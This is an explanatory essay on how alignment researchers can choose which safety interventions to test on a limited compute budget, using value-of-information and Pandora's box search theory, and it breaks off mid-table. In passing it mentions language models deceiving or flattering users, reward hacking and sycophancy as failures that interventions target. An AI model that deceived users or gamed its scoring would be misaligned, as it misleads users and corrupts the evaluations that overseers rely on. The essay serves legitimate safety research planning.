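# Choosing Which Alignment Interventions to Test on a Limited Budget

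## Why most alignment ideas cannot be tested properly

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Much of it deals with language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, which can deceive users, flatter them or comply with harmful requests. An alignment intervention is a change to a model's training, data, prompts or deployment that is meant to make the model behave more safely. Some papers call this a "mitigation". Testing an intervention means applying it to a model and measuring the effect. The evaluation budget is the computing power, money and staff time available for tests, and developers have many more interventions than it can cover.

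Some interventions change what a model learns from. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's training text, so that they made up about 1 percent of it. They gave the model a choice between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of short scenarios. It chose the unsafe action 9 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a model trained without the extra documents. Other interventions change how a model answers. A small model may state a fact correctly and then contradict it when the user offers a tip for a more pleasing reply. One remedy is to record the model's answer to the plain question and train it to give the same answer under pressure. A standing instruction to be honest is also an intervention, and it needs no training.

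### What a full test involves

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, includes most parts of a full test. The researchers had AI agents propose interventions against ten failures and tested each proposal on a small open model. Training took about 30 minutes on one GPU, the type of processor that does most AI computation.

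The trained model then went through three to five safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. On each benchmark the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the intervention had achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale ending at 1 has closed half the gap to the maximum score. The researchers took the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks, so an intervention that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They used another benchmark, which the agents never saw, to test whether the improvement carried over to unfamiliar questions.

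A benchmark for the failure an intervention targets can miss other problems the intervention causes. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, studied methods that train a model to answer different versions of a question consistently. One method reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) by 55 percentage points on average, but increased sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) by 19 points.

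An intervention can also make a model less useful, so a full test checks for this. Chen and colleagues used 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 maths problems and 200 instruction-following tasks. They rejected an intervention only if the 95 percent confidence interval of its score on one of these sets was entirely below the original model's interval. With samples this small, a loss of up to roughly 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten interventions they reported, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and all ten passed. The check can detect a very large loss, but passing it is weak evidence that the model lost no capability.

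A proper test also needs repeat runs, because training has a random element. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, such as the order in which the model sees its examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained models several times on the same data with the same settings and changed only the seed. In the most extreme case, the model from one run fulfilled 73 percent of unsafe requests and the model from another fulfilled 82 percent. A researcher who trained only one model with an intervention and one without it could easily mistake a nine-point difference like this for the effect of the intervention.

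Repeats are also the part researchers most often drop. Africa and Mani ran five seeds on models of up to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) but only one on their 70-billion-parameter models, for lack of computing power. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources for a second seed. *SHARD* (2026), which describes another safety-training method, sampled one trained model's answers five times instead of repeating the training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) gives the reason for such shortcuts: questioning a model many times takes little compute compared with training it again. Resampling reduces uncertainty about that one model, but it doesn't show how a second training run would have turned out, and the intervention's effect depends on that too.

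The last part is replication on a larger model, since developers want to know about the models they will release. Chen and colleagues repeated their chosen methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, still far smaller than a leading commercial model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, another Anthropic team (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) tried one of its best small-model methods on a production model. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

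### What a test costs

Thirty minutes on one GPU is near the bottom of the range. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best record of ordinary compute use. It covers 2,653 machine-learning experiments that used 171,862 GPU-hours, or about 65 each. Runs of reinforcement learning on code, in which a model writes programs and learns from the scores, averaged about 407 GPU-hours. Most of the experiments aimed to improve performance, not safety, but alignment interventions use the same kinds of training and have similar costs. The table uses Wang and colleagues' rate of $3 per GPU-hour and ignores differences between GPU models.

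| One run | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short training of a small model (Chen and colleagues) | 0.5 | $1.50 |
| Average of 2,653 experiments (Wang and colleagues) | 65 | $190 |
| Reinforcement learning on code (Wang and colleagues) | 407 | $1,220 |
| Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch (Tice and colleagues) | 20,000 | $60,000 |

The last run costs about 40,000 times as much as the first. Each figure covers a single run, without repeats or a larger model, and mostly leaves out the work of designing and checking the experiment. Cheap tests also work for only some failures. Chen and colleagues expect that harder ones may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that observing them reliably could take many long runs.

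AI has made research ideas very cheap. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) records a cost of roughly 3 to 19 cents for each idea an AI system generates and saves, leaving out some failed attempts. The human researchers who contributed ideas to the study by Chen and colleagues had up to eight hours for each one, at $150 an hour, so a single idea could cost $1,200. Training a small model on it three times cost about $5. For someone with access to small models, an idea therefore used to cost more than the training needed to test it, but with AI it now costs less.

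In a larger experiment with 100 ideas, testing would cost far more than generating the ideas or forecasting their results. Generating them at 19 cents each costs $19. Wang and colleagues also had a language model forecast the results of experiments before anyone ran them, at about $6.30 for 16 forecasts, so forecasts for all 100 would cost about $39. Testing the 100 ideas by reinforcement learning on code, with three seeds each, would take about 122,000 GPU-hours and cost about $366,000. *AIM* (2026), which presents a system for managing research ideas, likewise says the main cost is getting reliable evidence about an idea's quality.

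Alignment ideas are easy to generate, but most are not good. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a gap between how promising AI-generated ideas look and how they perform in experiments. A developer with a limited budget cannot test every idea, and this gap makes it unsafe to choose among them on appeal alone.

### Two errors

An intervention goes through four steps: someone proposes it, someone forecasts whether it will work, an experiment tests it, and the developer decides whether to deploy it. The forecast is often just a senior researcher's view that one proposal looks better than another. People, rather than AI agents, still seem to make these judgements. *rTaste* (2026) reports that an assessment by the evaluation organisation METR found no evidence that any of four leading AI developers relied on AI agents to set research agendas or budgets.

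A poor forecast can lead a developer to test an idea that fails or to skip one that would have worked. Better forecasting reduces both errors, while a larger budget lets the developer find more working ideas but also means testing more that fail. Suppose that 10 of 100 ideas work and the budget covers 20 tests. Choosing at random finds two working ideas on average, so 18 tests go to failures and eight working ideas go untested. Doubling the budget finds four on average, but 36 tests go to failures. If a forecast instead places six working ideas among the first 20 tests, 14 tests go to failures and four working ideas go untested.

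Wen and colleagues ran into both errors when they studied how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's judgments as guidance. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work. Their AI agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, and nobody would have found this out if those expectations had decided what to test. It is hard to tell how often the second error happens because an untested idea produces no result, whereas the first error at least produces a negative result for the money spent.

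A bad result can also come from a flawed test. Wen and colleagues give the example of a run that fails because training becomes unstable. A search rule based only on the final score may then rule out the whole line of research, even though a second run with different settings might have worked.

### Prior, posterior, noise, proxy and regret

The prior is the set of probabilities that a researcher assigns to an intervention's possible effects before testing it. In the simplest case there are two possibilities, and the researcher gives an intervention a 20 percent chance of working. The posterior is the prior after an update on the test result. Suppose a working intervention passes the test 80 percent of the time and a useless one passes 10 percent of the time. After a pass, the probability that the intervention works is

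(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.67

After a failure, the researcher's confidence that the intervention works drops to about 5 percent. A pass more than triples the researcher's initial confidence but still leaves a one in three chance that the intervention does nothing.

Measurement noise is variation in a test's result that the intervention didn't cause. Wang and colleagues retrained and re-evaluated one unchanged maths model 21 times, and its score had a standard deviation of 0.586 percentage points. If an intervention's results vary as much, the difference between the average of n runs with it and n runs without it has a standard error of 0.586 × √(2/n). Each group then needs three runs for a true gain of one point to be at least two standard errors above zero. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, so a gain of half a point needs 11 runs per group.

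A proxy test is a cheap test used to predict the result of an expensive one. One would have worked well for Tice and colleagues. In one version of their experiment, they added their documents throughout training, which used 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). In another, they added them in a short extra stage at the end, which used 1 billion. After identical further training, the short version chose the unsafe action 15.2 percent of the time and the long version 13.2 percent.

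A proxy can also rank methods in the wrong order. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared methods for adjusting a model after its main training, in about 240 runs of roughly one GPU-hour each. Among the five methods tried at both sizes, the best and worst at 1.5 billion parameters swapped places at 7 billion. The scores were for school-level maths, and differences in answer formatting explain part of the reversal, so safety rankings might not reverse in the same way. Still, a developer who used the small model to eliminate the weakest method would have dropped the one that scored best on the larger model.

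Regret is the gain lost by choosing something other than the best available option. If a developer tests three of 16 interventions, and the best of the three reduces deception by 9 points when the best of all 16 would reduce it by 12, the regret is 3 points. Researchers can calculate regret when they have results for all 16 interventions, but the developer cannot because it tested only three.

### Three separate questions

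A developer with a limited evaluation budget must decide what to test, how much of the budget to use on each test, and when to stop. For example, a budget of 3,000 GPU-hours covers seven runs if each run takes 407. Forecasts help most directly with choosing which interventions get those runs. An intervention with a small chance of a large benefit may deserve a run more than one that is likely to succeed but would help little.

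Seven runs could test seven interventions once each, or two interventions three times each with one run left over. Testing more interventions covers more ideas, but each result is less reliable, and the intervention that scores best is more likely to have done so by luck. The right balance depends on how large the effects are compared with the noise, and on whether a proxy test can replace some of the runs.

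A developer can stop a single test or the whole search. It can abandon a run halfway if the early scores look poor, provided that early scores predict final ones. It can also end the search once it has a good enough intervention, even with budget left. Chen and colleagues had their agents work until 48 hours had passed or their scores stopped improving. The choice of when to stop also affects the other two questions, because a developer that can drop a failing test early risks less on each one and can try more doubtful ideas.

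## Weitzman's two technologies: what a test is worth before it is run

A test helps a developer only if its result could change what the developer does. If the developer would deploy an intervention whatever the result, even a perfectly accurate test adds nothing to the decision. Decision theorists therefore value a test, before anyone runs it, by how much better the developer expects to do by deciding after the test than by deciding now. They call this the value of information.

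### To deploy or not

Suppose a developer is considering one intervention against deception. The effect is the number of percentage points by which the intervention lowers a model's deception rate, minus any drawbacks, so zero means no net improvement over the current model. The developer's forecast of the effect is a normal distribution (a bell curve). The prior mean, m, is the developer's best guess, and the prior spread, s, is the standard deviation, so the developer sees about a two-thirds chance that the true effect lies within s points of m. The test's measurement noise is also normally distributed, with standard deviation e.

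After seeing a result x, the developer moves its forecast part of the way towards x:

posterior mean = m + (x − m) × s²/(s² + e²)

A noisy test has a large e and moves the forecast only a little. Nobody knows x before the test, but the developer can calculate how far the forecast is likely to move. The future posterior mean has an average of m and a standard deviation of

t = s²/√(s² + e²)

With a test, the developer deploys if the posterior mean is above zero and otherwise keeps the current model. Its expected gain is then the posterior mean or zero, whichever is larger. Without a test, its expected gain is m or zero, whichever is larger. The average difference between deciding with the test and deciding without it is

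value of information = t[φ(z) − zΦ(−z)], where z = |m|/t

Here |m| is the absolute value of m, and z is the distance from the forecast to the point where the decision would change, in units of t. φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(−z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −z. Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, trace the function in brackets to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s.

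A developer has two interventions and a test with 3 points of noise. One intervention is a data filter that removes dishonest conversations from the training text. It has worked on similar models, so the developer forecasts an effect of +4 with a spread of 2. The other is a new reward scheme for reinforcement learning. The developer expects it to backfire but thinks it might work very well, so the forecast is −2 with a spread of 6.

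For the data filter, t is 4/√13, or about 1.11, and z is 3.61. The test is worth about 0.00004 points. Only a measured effect below −9 would stop the developer from deploying the filter, and the chance of that is about 1 in 6,400.

For the reward scheme, t is 36/√45, or about 5.37, and z is 0.37. The developer would not deploy the scheme without a test, but would deploy it if the test measured an effect above +0.5. That has a 35.5 percent chance of happening, and the posterior mean would then average 3.63 points, so the test is worth about 0.355 × 3.63, or 1.29 points. The developer should therefore test the intervention with the worse forecast and deploy the other without testing it.

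The tiny value of testing the filter depends heavily on the spread of the forecast. If the spread were 6 instead of 2, the same test would be worth 0.71 points. A developer who skips a test because the answer seems obvious is assuming that its confidence is justified. The test's value also depends on the forecast's shape. If very large effects are more common than a normal curve predicts, the best test size changes too, as the next section shows with Microsoft's product tests.

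Tests of two interventions can be equally valuable if the one with the lower mean forecast has the larger spread. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) illustrates this with sets of experiments that have different means and spreads but are equally valuable to test. In the example here, testing an intervention with a forecast of zero and a spread of 4 is worth 1.28 points, almost the same as testing the reward scheme.

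Even a perfect test of the filter would be worth only 0.017 points, compared with 1.53 for a perfect test of the reward scheme. These upper limits are easy to calculate because they don't depend on any assumption about noise. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* uses such a limit as a shortcut in medical trials. If perfect information would not be worth enough, researchers can stop without calculating the value of an imperfect result.

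### Value for money

A test is worth running if its expected value exceeds its expected cost. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls the difference the expected net benefit of sampling. Suppose the developer would pay $5,000 for each point of improvement. The reward scheme's test is then worth about $6,400. If it costs $1,220, about as much as one run of reinforcement learning on code, its net benefit is about $5,200. The filter's test would be worth running only if it cost less than about 20 cents.

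When the budget can't cover every worthwhile test, the obvious approach is to rank tests by value per GPU-hour. Suppose the developer also has six minor changes to its training data, each with a forecast of zero and a spread of 2. Testing one of them is worth 0.44 points and takes 65 GPU-hours, which is 6.8 points per 1,000 GPU-hours. Testing the reward scheme takes 407 GPU-hours and is worth 3.2 points per 1,000. Testing all six data changes would take 390 GPU-hours and appears to be worth 2.66 points, about twice as much as testing the reward scheme.

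That total is right only if the results are independent, the developer can deploy every change that passes, and the benefits add up. If the changes conflict and only one can go into the final model, the developer gains only from the best one, and the six tests together are worth 1.41 points. If the changes are six versions of one idea with the same true effect, the tests measure one effect six times and are together worth 0.68 points, about half as much as testing the reward scheme. Ranking by value per unit of cost puts the data changes first in every case, because it calculates each test's value as if the other interventions did not exist.

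Alignment interventions are likely to overlap in this way. Several methods may train a model to resist the same kind of pressure, so a developer that has deployed one gains less from the next. The developer may need only the best of them, in which case the order of the tests matters as well as the value of each test.

### Alpha and omega

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem in which the searcher can test many options but will use only one. He began with a research department looking for a cheaper way to make a product. The department can develop two technologies, alpha and omega, but would use only one, and it doesn't know how much money either would save until it has paid to develop it. The interest rate is 10 percent per period, so the department divides a saving that arrives one period later by 1.1, and one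 that arrives two periods later by 1.21.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Research cost | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55 | 240 or 0 |
| Probabilities | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Average saving | 77.5 | 48 |
| Expected value if it is the only one developed | 55.5 | 19.7 |

Alpha is cheaper and faster, and its savings have a higher average, a better worst case and less variation. Weitzman expected most economists and engineers to start with Alpha.

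Suppose the department does. If alpha turns out to save 100, developing omega as well would bring the expected value down to 85.8, so the department stops. If alpha saves only 55, developing omega raises the expected value slightly, to 56.0, so the department continues. The expected value of starting with alpha is

−15 + (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 56.0)/1.1 = 55.9

Now suppose it starts with omega. If omega saves 240, the department stops and never pays for alpha. If omega saves nothing, the department develops alpha, which is worth 55.5 at that point. The expected value is

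−20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 55.5)/1.21 = 56.3

The department should develop omega first, even though it has an 80 percent chance of failing. Success would end the search early with a very good result, and the department can still develop alpha if omega fails. Starting with omega is worth only 0.4 more than starting with alpha, partly because omega takes twice as long to develop. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) uses the same example without delays or interest, which makes starting with omega worth 78 and starting with alpha worth 75.

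Alpha is still the more valuable technology. Losing alpha would cut the value of the department's whole programme to 19.7, while losing omega would cut it only to 55.5. Weitzman's point was that the more valuable project is not always the one to research first. A developer that ranks interventions by how good they are likely to be may therefore not be ranking them in the best order for testing.

### Reservation prices

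Comparing every possible order is easy with two options but quickly becomes unmanageable with more. Weitzman found a much simpler method. The searcher gives each option a reservation price, the best result already in hand at which testing that option stops being worth its cost. Call this price z, a different quantity from the z in the value-of-information formula. At the reservation price, keeping z and paying for one more test have the same expected value:

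z = −(cost) + (average of the larger of z and the new result)/(discount)

For alpha, the new result beats z only if it is 100:

z = −15 + (0.5 × 100 + 0.5z)/1.1, so z ≈ 55.8

For omega, it beats z only if it is 240:

z = −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8z)/1.21, so z ≈ 58.0

Two rules then give the best possible strategy:

- Selection: if the search continues, test the untested option with the highest reservation price.
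- Stopping: stop when the best result so far exceeds the reservation price of every untested option.

The department starts with omega because its reservation price, 58.0, is higher than alpha's, 55.8. If omega saves 240, the search ends because 240 exceeds alpha's reservation price. If omega saves nothing, the department goes on to alpha. Each reservation price depends only on that option's own cost, delay and possible results, so adding a hundred more technologies would not change either one.

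Results below the reservation price don't affect it. If alpha's worse outcome were a saving of 0 instead of 55, alpha's value on its own would drop from 55.5 to 30.5, but its reservation price would still be 55.8. The searcher can always go back to something better, so how badly an option fails doesn't affect when to test it. But spreading out the good results raises the reservation price. Weitzman concluded that options with a low probability of a high payoff should be "prime candidates for early investigation".

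Weitzman's searcher must test an option before using it, but the developer in the earlier example could deploy the data filter untested. Suppose each test costs the equivalent of half a point of improvement. If the developer must test everything it deploys, the filter's reservation price is about 3.9 points and the reward scheme's is about 3.0, so it tests the filter first. If it can deploy the filter untested, testing the filter is almost worthless. A developer therefore has to decide whether it will deploy untested interventions before it can calculate which test to run. The best strategy is harder to find when the developer may either test an intervention or deploy it untested. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, researchers have proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no fast method is known for large numbers of options.

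### When an idea either works or fails

Many forecasts give only a probability that an idea will work. Suppose that an intervention succeeds with probability p and is then worth R, that it is otherwise worth nothing, and that the test costs c. Without discounting, the reservation price is the z at which the expected improvement over z equals the cost, or p(R − z) = c. This gives

z = R − c/p

If all the ideas have the same R, the developer should test them in order of p/c, the probability of success per dollar. Weitzman notes that this is also the best way to search for a lost object. If the payoffs differ, an idea that is less likely to succeed can come first. Suppose each test costs 5. An idea with a 50 percent chance of being worth 20 and one with a 10 percent chance of being worth 100 both have an expected net gain of 5, but their reservation prices are 10 and 50, so the developer should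 test the second idea first.

If the developer has nothing better than the current model, which counts as zero, an idea is worth testing only if its reservation price is positive. Auster and Che (2026), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, state the condition in this form, and it is equivalent to

p > c/R

If a test costs 10 and a working intervention is worth R = 100, the test needs at least a 10 percent chance of success to justify its cost. This threshold rises if the developer already has a result worth y, because a success then adds only R − y. With y at 50, the threshold is 20 percent.

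The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. Suppose a kind of intervention works 30 percent of the time but the developer forecasts 5 percent. At that forecast, the reservation price is −100, so the developer never tests it. Each skipped test forgoes an expected gain of 20, and the developer never gets a result that could show the forecast was wrong. If the developer instead forecasts 30 percent for something that works 5 percent of the time, it runs tests, sees them fail and lowers its forecast.

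Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that it can occur even when people don't abandon an option completely. In one example, the payoffs average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a learner tries an option twice. If the average so far is positive, the learner tries it ten more times, and if it is negative, only once more. The final estimate is 0.14 too low on average, and about 59 percent of learners end up with a negative one. Early bad luck carries more weight than early good luck because the learner collects less evidence after it. Learners who update their beliefs correctly are right on average, but under normal distributions most of them still end up with a belief below the prior mean.

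Testing each option once is therefore not enough protection against abandoning the better one. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives the standard example, in which each of two options either succeeds or fails on every trial. If the better option fails its only trial and the worse one succeeds, someone who always picks the option with the best record will never try the better one again. A later section covers the evidence that forecasts of unfamiliar ideas are biased.

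### Learning the forecasts while searching

Weitzman assumed that the searcher knows the exact probability of every result. Recent work drops this assumption and has the searcher repeat the problem over many rounds, with the same options but fresh results each time. In *Improved Regret and Contextual Linear Extension for Pandora's Box and Prophet Inequality* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the searcher starts by testing every option once. Before each later round, the searcher replaces each option's record of past results with an optimistic version, which shifts probability from lower results to higher ones. The searcher calculates the shift separately at each level of result, using the option's past results and the number of times it has been tested. While an option has had only a few tests, the searcher treats it as certain to give the best possible result, and the shift shrinks as results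 accumulate. The searcher applies Weitzman's rules to these optimistic records, and so returns to neglected options.

With n options and T rounds, the method's total regret grows roughly in proportion to √(nT), which is close to the best any method can do. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Monotone Stochastic Optimization under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Hu and Ghuge, 2026) extended this rate to a broad class of similar problems. Its method, too, may leave some options poorly understood, but an error about an option adds little regret if the searcher would rarely test it.

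A developer with 100 ideas and 20 tests can't begin by testing each one once. It could group the ideas into kinds of intervention, such as data changes, standing instructions and reward schemes, and test at least one example of each kind. Average regret per round falls roughly as √(n/T), where n is the number of kinds and T is the number of rounds, so ten kinds would need on the order of 1,000 rounds to bring it to a tenth of its original scale, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is realistic for half-hour runs on small models but not for runs that cost $60,000.

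Learning works best when each trial uses very few resources. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats each answer a language model generates as one test and describes a method that learns when to stop as it generates answers. The method matched the quality achieved with a fixed number of answers while generating 15 to 35 percent fewer on average.

Auster and Che studied a searcher who has no probabilities and wants to limit the worst possible regret. In the worst case for this searcher, at most one option contains a prize. If there are many options with similar costs, the chance that the searcher tests anything falls towards zero. The searcher may believe that a prize exists, but gives up because nothing indicates where to start. Auster and Che suggest giving the searcher recommendations. Even a rough forecast could serve as a recommendation for a developer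 facing a hundred similar-looking proposals.

### Correlated, partial and parallel tests

Weitzman warned that the rule "does not readily generalize", and several of the exceptions are normal in alignment research, including a fixed number of tests. If the department can develop only one technology, it should choose alpha, which is worth 55.5 on its own, over omega, which is worth 19.7. Starting with omega is better only if the department can develop alpha afterwards. A searcher with a budget for m of n options must first work out which m to consider, and can then use Weitzman's rule to order them.

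Correlated options cause a deeper problem, because a result for one changes the forecasts for others. Suppose a small version of an intervention costs 5 to test and would be worth 20, a large version costs 30 to test and would be worth 200, and each has a 10 percent chance of working. Their reservation prices are −30 and −100, so a developer following the rule would test neither. But if the two versions always work or fail together, the developer can test the small one, mainly as a proxy for the large one, and continue only if it succeeds. The small test costs 5 and gives a 10 percent chance of a net gain of 170 from the large version, for an expected gain of 12.

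No adjustment to the separate reservation prices can fully solve this. Vu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Staged Pandora's Box*, constructed two problems whose options have the same individual costs and probabilities but are related in different ways, so the best first test differs. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) uses Weitzman's rule as an approximation in Bayesian optimisation, which searches for good settings by updating a statistical model of the untested ones after each result. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) adds a matching rule for when to stop. Vu and colleagues proved that recalculating the prices after each result loses little if each result only slightly changes the value of the other options. This condition is plausible for a data filter and a reward scheme, but not for six versions of one idea.

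Splitting a test into stages can make an idea worth testing under Weitzman's rule. Suppose an idea has an 8 percent chance of being worth 100, and a test costs 10. The chance of success is below the 10 percent needed to cover the cost, so the expected gain is −2 and the reservation price is −25. Now split the test into a first stage that costs 2 and a conclusive second stage that costs 8, which the developer runs only if the idea passes the first. If 90 percent of working ideas and 20 percent of useless ones pass the first stage, about 26 percent pass overall, and the developer usually saves the cost of the second stage. The expected gain rises to about 3.2 and the reservation price to about 44, so the first stage is worth running.

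Vu and colleagues give a general method for calculating such prices when the options are independent and the stages come in a fixed order. They distinguish results that only inform the next decision, such as a score from a small proxy model, from results the searcher can keep, such as a partly trained model that may already be good enough to deploy. As with Weitzman's rule, the searcher always continues with the option with the highest current price. The method no longer works if the searcher may skip the cheap stage and go straight to the full test. Vu and colleagues cite a proof that this version of the problem is NP-hard.

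Running tests in parallel also changes the calculation, because researchers must choose a whole batch before seeing any results. *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each batch has a setup cost of 10 and can hold two options, each costing 1 more to test. Option A has a 10 percent chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing, while option B is certain to be worth 9. Testing A alone loses 1 on average and testing B alone loses 2, so a developer that judges the tests one at a time would reject both. Testing them together costs 12 and gives an expected best result of 18.1, for an average gain of 6.1.

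Batching options that are next to each other in Weitzman's order doesn't solve this. Dughmi and colleagues add an option that is certain to be worth 100 but costs 91. Its reservation price falls between those of A and B, and every batch of neighbours then loses money. Still, when a developer can test each option only once, the best set of batches fixed in advance, tested in the best order, achieves at least half the value of the best plan that forms new batches as results arrive.

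### The SWOG pilot

Organisations that fund medical trials have tried using such calculations in real decisions. One example is a pilot at SWOG, a cancer trials network funded by the US National Cancer Institute. Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, estimated the value of nine proposed trials between February 2015 and December 2016. SWOG's executive committee, which chooses the proposals to send on for possible funding, scored each proposal before and after seeing the estimates.

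The researchers used a method that Bennette, Veenstra and colleagues designed to be quick enough for SWOG's review process (*Development and Evaluation of an Approach to Using Value of Information Analyses*, 2016). They started with a prior for the treatment's effect and simulated the results the trial might produce at its planned size. They then compared the treatment decisions doctors would make with and without those results, counting healthcare costs and quality-adjusted life years, which combine length and quality of life. Finally, they multiplied the difference by the number of patients likely to face the decision over ten years.

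| Cancer | Trial size | Estimated value ($ billion) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach | 219 | −1.1 | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Breast | 276 | 2.4 | 2.75 | 2.88 |
| Pancreatic | 132 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Breast | 60 | −0.033 | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Breast | 1,000 | −0.067 | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| Bladder | 616 | 2.4 | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Colorectal | 86 | −1.1 | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| Colorectal | 102 | −2.1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
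| Unknown origin | 600 | 16.4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Scores ran from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The deploy-or-not formula can never give a negative value, because a decision-maker is free to ignore a result. But several of SWOG's estimates were negative, mainly because a successful trial would lead doctors to prescribe a drug whose cost exceeded the value placed on its health benefits.

Scores changed for eight of the nine proposals, and the ranking changed too, but no proposal moved from approval to rejection or the reverse. It is also doubtful that the committee based its changes on the estimates. Seven scores got worse, including those of two trials with positive estimates. The trial with by far the highest estimate started with the worst score and kept it. Carlson and colleagues found no association between the estimates and the direction or size of the changes. They also did not have the committee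 rescore any proposals without the estimates, so further discussion alone might have changed some scores.

Some investigators objected that drug prices were outside their control and would change, so the researchers added an estimate that left out treatment costs. Others said that the totals put trials for rare cancers at a disadvantage, so the researchers added a value per patient. Of the 12 committee members who answered the final survey, six agreed that the estimates had helped. Five supported making them a regular part of the review, five were neutral and two were opposed.

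Such calculations remain uncommon. *Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks* reviewed 78 studies of how organisations set research priorities and found that only six used mainly quantitative methods such as value of information. Most used surveys, workshops or other ways of reaching a consensus. A calculation can usefully give researchers a reason to stop running studies. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2*, which advises on research into how to run trials, added a value-of-information criterion because its five existing criteria were unlikely ever to lead anyone to decide against another study.

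The SWOG researchers had particular trouble obtaining the prior, which is also the hardest input for an alignment team to supply. Cancer specialists struggled to say how uncertain they were about a treatment. To limit optimism, the researchers surveyed the whole committee for the disease, not just the people proposing the trial, and showed its members how often past trials had succeeded. As an alternative to the survey, they used SWOG's own record of how often its trials had met their goals. An AI developer could use its record of past tests in the same way if it kept the failures as well as the successes.

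## Microsoft Bing: many small tests or a few large ones

Microsoft keeps such a record for its search engine, Bing. It tries out changes with A/B tests, in which a random group of users gets the changed version and another gets the current one. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) used past results to study how a company should divide a limited number of users among its ideas.

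In their version of the problem, the company decides how many users each test will get, sees all the results at once and then chooses which ideas to adopt. Unlike Weitzman's searcher, who can use only one option, the company can adopt as many ideas as it likes, and their benefits add up. The result of a test with n users is the true effect plus noise with a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ measures how much individual users vary. A test with a quarter of the users is therefore twice as noisy. The company adopts an idea if the posterior mean of its effect is higher than the cost of implementing it, whether or not the result is statistically significant.

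The best way to divide users among tests depends on how the value of a test grows with its size. If doubling the number of users in a test more than doubles its value, the company should concentrate its users on a few ideas, and if the value less than doubles, it should spread them across many.

### Thin and fat tails

The tails of a distribution are its extremes. A normal distribution has thin tails. If the effects of ideas were normally distributed, about one idea in 44 would be more than two standard deviations above average, but only one in 32,000 would be more than four above. In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability falls much more slowly as effects get larger. The probability of an effect larger than x is roughly proportional to x^−α, where α is the tail exponent, and a lower exponent means a fatter tail. Suppose α is 1.3 and one idea in 100 improves a product by more than 1 percent.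 Then about one in 250 improves it by more than 2 percent, and one in 2,000 by more than 10 percent.

A small test can find a very large effect because the effect stands out from the noise. An earlier draft, *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), gives a simple argument for when such tests are enough. Suppose the company adopts only ideas that score at least five standard errors above average. It will then catch almost every idea whose true effect is more than seven standard errors above average. That threshold is proportional to 1/√n, and the total benefit from effects above a threshold T is proportional to T^−(α−1). Combining the two gives

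value of a small test ∝ n^((α−1)/2)

The power of n is 1 when α is 3. When α is 1.3, the power is 0.15, so doubling a test's users raises its value by only 11 percent, while splitting the original users between two ideas raises the total value by 80 percent. When α is 5, the power is 2, and splitting the users halves the total value. Azevedo and colleagues proved a more exact version of this result for small tests of ideas that are harmful on average. In very large tests, extra users add little however thick the tail is, because they mainly settle cases where the true effect is close to zero and a mistake does little harm.

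*The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) gives a thin-tailed example in which a company can try a change in some of its business units, such as shops. The company expects the change to reduce revenue by 5 percent, with a spread of 5 points, and σ is 30 points per unit. The table applies the value-of-information formula to a company that has 100 units for testing and many ideas with this forecast.

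| Ideas tested | Units per idea | Total value (points of revenue) |
|---|---|---|
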